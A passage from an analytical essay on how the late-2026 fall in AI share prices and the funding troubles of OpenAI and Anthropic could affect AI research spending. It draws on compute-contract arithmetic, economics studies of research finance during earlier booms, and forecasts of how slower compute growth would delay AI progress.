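| Revenue per year | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| Shortfall per year | $123 billion | $43 billion |
| Time until $250 billion runs out | about 2 years | almost 6 years |

The money would probably last longer than this, because suppliers deliver data centers gradually, which should make the early bills smaller. To break even, Anthropic would have to raise its revenue to about 2.8 times the third-quarter rate under the five-year schedule, or 1.6 times under the ten-year one. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and grew by 45% in the third. Anthropic is therefore betting on growth well below what it has recently achieved, but that growth has to last for years. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic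 to need even more compute than it has ordered.

### The fall in AI shares

Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, reached its highest share price on October 6. By November 20, its shares had fallen 47.5%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Anthropic's shares rose as high as $115.10 on their first day and closed the next day at $88.91, not far above their original price of $83.

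Doubts about AI's returns were only part of the reason AI stocks fell. One early drop followed a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). But Nvidia also lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal, and American regulators began investigating its accounts. Credit tightened, and voters in the midterm elections backed moratoriums on new data centers. Meanwhile, Nvidia reported very strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027.

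In the latest drop, on December 4, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 8% after reports that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI and others, fell by 12%. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) links the falls partly to a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, when the company had expected nearly 20% more. Anthropic's shares rose by 4% that day. One day's trading proves little, but it looks more like investors choosing between AI companies than giving up on all of them.

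OpenAI has also had trouble raising money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and it has since lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments. At the start of November the company had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (HedgeCo Insights, 2026), and a month later it still hadn't completed the round.

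OpenAI now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The market's fall did not cause the original delay. Chief executive Sam Altman had already moved the listing to 2027 in mid-September, three weeks before Nvidia's peak, and said then that markets weren't the reason (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). But until it lists, OpenAI depends more on the private investors who have been hesitating.

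### Are customers getting their money's worth?

People who doubt that customers benefit often cite *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA, which concluded that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It relied on a few dozen interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of public projects, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. It also describes older products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that programmers wrote far more code with AI but released only 30% more software, which is better evidence that some of the benefit is lost before release.

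Customers have nevertheless kept buying. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then to more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the company made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters it has disclosed. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

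Anthropic's net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge reflecting the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing, as the company told investors to expect (EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026)). Mowshowitz thinks its third quarter was weaker partly because customers disliked some of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If so, some of the business went to a competitor and demand for AI held up. That explanation became less convincing once OpenAI missed its own target, a miss the Wall Street Journal attributed to slowing demand from businesses and consumers.

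Investors could lose money even if customers benefit enormously. Parekh expects OpenAI to undercut Anthropic now that everyone can see Anthropic's margins. Suppose a company would pay $100 for work that costs an AI lab $30 to provide. A lab with no competitors could charge close to $100, but competition among several labs with similar models might push the price down to $35. The customer would then gain $65, and the lab would have $5 to put toward developing its next model. To shareholders, the low profits would look like evidence that AI doesn't work, even though the cause was that rivals had caught up.

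### How a shortfall reaches the research budget

A hypothetical lab has $20 billion in yearly revenue. It has contracts for $24 billion of compute a year, and it uses half for research and half to serve customers. Salaries and other costs add $6 billion. Its spending totals $30 billion, so it needs $10 billion a year from investors.

If investors stop paying, the lab can't quickly cut the $24 billion, because it owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. Only the other $6 billion is easy to cut, and the lab would still be $4 billion short if it dismissed everyone. Its managers have to combine several measures:

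| Measure | Effect on the $10 billion gap | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Cut salaries and other costs by a third | Saves $2 billion | Fewer researchers |
| Rent out all research chips at half their contract price | Brings in $6 billion | No chips left |
| Spend savings | Covers the gap until they run out | None at first |
| Renegotiate contracts | Depends on the suppliers | Fewer chips later |
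| Raise revenue by 50% with the same efficiency | Closes the gap | Half of the research chips move to customers |

The first two measures together end research at the lab and still leave it $2 billion short. The managers would avoid cutting spending on the chips that serve customers, because every $12 spent on those chips brings in $20 of revenue. Nearly all of the cuts therefore have to come from research.

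Even commercial success can hurt research. If revenue grew by 50%, the lab would no longer need investors, but it would need 50% more compute to serve its customers. If its total compute stayed fixed, research compute would fall from $12 billion to $6 billion. The lab could avoid this only by making its models cheaper to run or charging more for them.

If returns disappoint, companies would probably cut speculative projects first. Customers don't notice when these projects end, and the people running them can rarely promise results before the money runs out. But a small group doesn't cost much, so closing it saves little. Managers who need to save billions have to spend less on chips, which leaves fewer for large experiments and possibly for the next flagship model.

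A supplier like CoreWeave might accept later payments or a smaller order, because the lab's bankruptcy would leave it with a building full of chips and no customer for them. But CoreWeave also has lenders to repay, so a delay that saves the lab could put CoreWeave in financial difficulty.

A different kind of downturn could make exploratory research easier. If customers leave and nobody else wants to rent the chips, the lab still has to pay for them, so an experiment adds little cost beyond electricity. A chip like the H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.3 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about 10 cents an hour to run, compared with the $2 rental price used in earlier sections. A manager with idle chips would have much less reason to refuse an unusual experiment, as long as the company still employed the researcher who wanted to run it.

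University researchers could benefit too. A training run of 10^23 operations, which costs about $225,000 at $2 an hour, would cost about $56,000 if rents fell to 50 cents. Telecom companies created a similar surplus in the 1990s by laying far too much fiber-optic cable. Many of them went bankrupt, and internet companies then bought capacity cheaply. Researchers would have less time to use a surplus of AI chips, however, because chips become outdated within several years, while cables stay useful for decades.

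The effect on research depends on whether investment falls while demand for chips stays high, or demand falls too. In late 2026 the market looks closer to the first case. Anthropic paid higher prices for short-term compute in the third quarter, which a company wouldn't do if good chips were idle. If investment fell under these conditions, researchers would have to compete with paying customers for chips while investors were providing less money.

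### What earlier booms did to research

The best-known study of this problem is *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), in which James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen examined American high-technology companies from 1990 to 2004. Corporate research grew very quickly in the 1990s and then fell, at about the same time as share prices. The economists asked whether the supply of money had caused the change or whether companies had just found better things to research.

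Young companies usually can't borrow much for research. Most research money goes to salaries, which leaves a bank with nothing to seize if the project fails. The bank also gets no share of a big success. So young companies pay for research out of their own earnings or by selling shares, and both sources grew during the boom.

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen tested whether each company's research spending rose and fell with its earnings and share issues, after accounting for its earlier research spending and its sales. They found a strong relationship among young companies but no significant effect among mature companies in the same industries. The comparison matters because a wave of new technical opportunities should have affected both groups. The effects for young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom in research.

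The comparison is imperfect because new opportunities might have mattered more to young companies. Those companies spent mainly on people, whereas frontier labs have enormous compute contracts. Still, the pattern suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed than Google, which can pay for research with advertising profits even if investors lose interest.

Savings can help companies maintain research spending during a downturn. In *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (2011), Brown and Petersen studied how American manufacturers used their cash as share prices rose and collapsed between 1998 and 2002. Young companies built up reserves when they could sell shares easily, then drew on them to keep their researchers. Brown and Petersen estimate that this made research spending about 75% less volatile than it would otherwise have been.

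Anthropic raised almost $120 billion as the market was falling, which puts it in a good position to continue its research through a downturn. OpenAI has had a harder time. A downturn might therefore badly hurt research at one lab while another carries on and hires people from the first.

Start-ups show how a boom affects the kind of research people attempt. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), compared companies that first received venture capital in busy and quiet markets between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in busy markets were more likely to fail, but those that went public were worth more when they listed, and had more patents and more citations to them.

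Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors had backed riskier and more original companies during booms. If investors had only become careless, we would expect more failures but no better successes. The extra money may also have helped the survivors grow, so the choice of companies isn't the only possible explanation for their success.

In a later paper, *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), they explained why original ideas need a busy market more than ordinary ones do. Investors like to pay in stages so they can stop if early results are bad. That works only if someone will provide the next stage's money. Suppose two start-ups each need $1 million for a first test and, if it succeeds, another $9 million:

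| | Original idea | Conventional idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test succeeds | 10% | 80% |
| Value of the company if it does | $40 million | $14 million |
| Expected gain when investors pay in stages | $2.1 million | $3 million |
| Expected gain when they pay all $10 million at once | −$6 million | $1.2 million |

In a good market, both start-ups get funded. If investors worry that later money won't arrive, they can protect a company by giving it all its funding upfront. That is still worthwhile for the conventional idea but a terrible investment for the original one, because nine times out of ten the company spends $9 million pursuing an idea that a $1 million test had already shown to be wrong.

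This is a risk for AMI Labs and Discovery Loop, which will probably need new investors before they can test a promising result at full scale. Discovery Loop announced its first round after two months of falling AI shares, so investors were still willing to fund ambitious research by famous people. Less famous founders would probably notice a change in the market first.

### How much would slower compute growth delay AI?

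In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made one of the few direct estimates of how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. They used OpenAI's own forecasts, in which its compute grows more slowly in later years. In one case, models that can do tasks that take a skilled person a month, with 80% success, arrive seven years later than they would if the past trend continued.

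The delay is long because slower compute growth also slows the discovery of better methods. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In a simple model of this process, methods improve at a steady rate only if research compute keeps growing, and halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the rate of improvement.

A rough calculation shows how much this link matters. By the estimates in an earlier section, effective compute has doubled about seven times every two years. The table shows how long the same seven doublings would take with slower growth in compute:

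| Growth in compute | If methods keep improving as before | If methods slow down in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Twofold a year | 2.8 years | 4 years |
| Capital spending stays level | about 3.3 years | about 7 years |
| None | 4.7 years | never |

Even if capital spending stayed level, companies would still add chips every year. The calculation assumes that they bought half of their existing computing power in the past year, that each dollar buys 35% more computing power every year, and that they keep their old chips. Their total computing power would then grow by 68% in the first year of level spending, 54% in the second and 48% in the third, which is still substantial but far slower than a fourfold increase.

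The true delay is probably between the two columns. Progress on methods would not slow immediately, since labs have a backlog of ideas to try. A company could also protect its largest training run by giving it a bigger share of the chips. But that would leave fewer chips for experiments, so progress might look healthy for a year or two and then weaken.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derived the link partly from the steady growth of both compute and ability from 2019 to 2025. Many other things also grew in those years, including the number of researchers, so this evidence is only suggestive. Their model also excludes the case where AI systems improve AI so quickly by themselves that more chips hardly matter. If models keep getting better at choosing experiments, as they did in *TasteVal*, labs could learn more from each chip and the delay would be shorter.

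### From falling shares to a winter

A fall in share prices alone has little effect on a lab's budget. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI would have to sell only 1.6% of the company at its current target valuation, or 3.2% if the valuation halved, and existing owners could easily accept that dilution. The budget is threatened when investors won't supply the money at any price the company would accept. Low share prices can also push researchers to leave, because much of their pay is in shares, though they may well go to another lab.

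Shares could fall further if OpenAI keeps missing its targets or if regulators find serious problems in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia is a particular risk because it invests in some of the companies that buy its chips. If it could no longer support them, some would buy fewer chips, Nvidia's revenue would drop, and it would have even less to invest. But Nvidia's orders are strong, and several causes of this fall had little to do with whether AI is useful.

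Spending can slow without a panic. A company can cut back without canceling anything, just by not signing its next contract. Two of the biggest spenders already have negative cash flow, lenders have become more cautious, and communities are resisting new data centers. In late October, several large technology companies reported or forecast capital spending below analysts' expectations.

Those contracts are also the best argument that spending won't fall soon. Anthropic can't back out of $800 billion of commitments because its shares fall for a month, and its suppliers have to build data centers to meet them. Companies short of chips will also hesitate to stop buying while their competitors continue. Spending will probably stay very high but stop growing by 80% a year, which would put compute growth in the middle rows of the table above.

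For a true winter, customers would also have to spend less. When the expert systems bust happened, yearly investment was around $1 billion and many buyers found the product too expensive to maintain. OpenAI and Anthropic together now have revenue of almost $120 billion a year at recent rates. Anthropic came within $570 million of breaking even in the third quarter, after paying for all of its research. OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was running at $50 billion a year, well above the $34 billion it spent in total in 2025. If its investors stopped funding it and its suppliers released it from its contracts, it could return to its 2025 budget, and 2025 was not an AI winter.

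The weak point in that argument is the condition about suppliers. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, and a company that owes more than it earns can fail even with good products and loyal customers. If a large lab failed, investors might abandon the whole field for a while, including sound companies. AI research also depends heavily on a few companies whose investors watch the same markets, so those investors could all lose confidence together, much as the funders of machine translation did after 1966. But governments now treat AI as a strategic technology, and most of universities' money doesn't depend on OpenAI's share sales.

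Writers on AI risk have considered a crash mainly because it could affect when very powerful AI arrives. In the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that spending can't keep growing at its recent pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first. Without that success, he estimated, repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050. On this view, very powerful AI is most likely to arrive either within the next few years, while compute is still growing fast, or much later.

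Benjamin Todd, who cofounded the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, pointed out in *AI stocks could crash* (2024) that AI shares are volatile enough to crash without any bad news about the technology. He worried that a crash would make people who had warned about rapid progress look foolish and would leave less money for AI safety, because many of its donors own AI shares.

Given Todd's point about volatility, this autumn's fall should change forecasts only a little. Suppose someone thinks very powerful AI is equally likely to arrive soon or late, and that a fall like this one had a 40% chance of happening if it arrives soon and a 60% chance if it arrives late. The fall should lower their estimate for an early arrival from 50% to 40%. If they mostly blame Nvidia's scandal and the elections, the two chances should be closer and the estimate should barely change. A long slowdown in chip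 purchases would be a much better reason to expect later dates, because it would directly delay the training runs and experiments that those forecasts assume.

Exploratory research could go through a winter while the rest of the field prospers. A few years would be enough if labs reserved their chips for serving customers and building flagship models, and investors preferred start-ups with early revenue. Total spending on AI could still set a record every year, and the usual signs of a winter, such as falling conference attendance or empty classrooms, might never appear.
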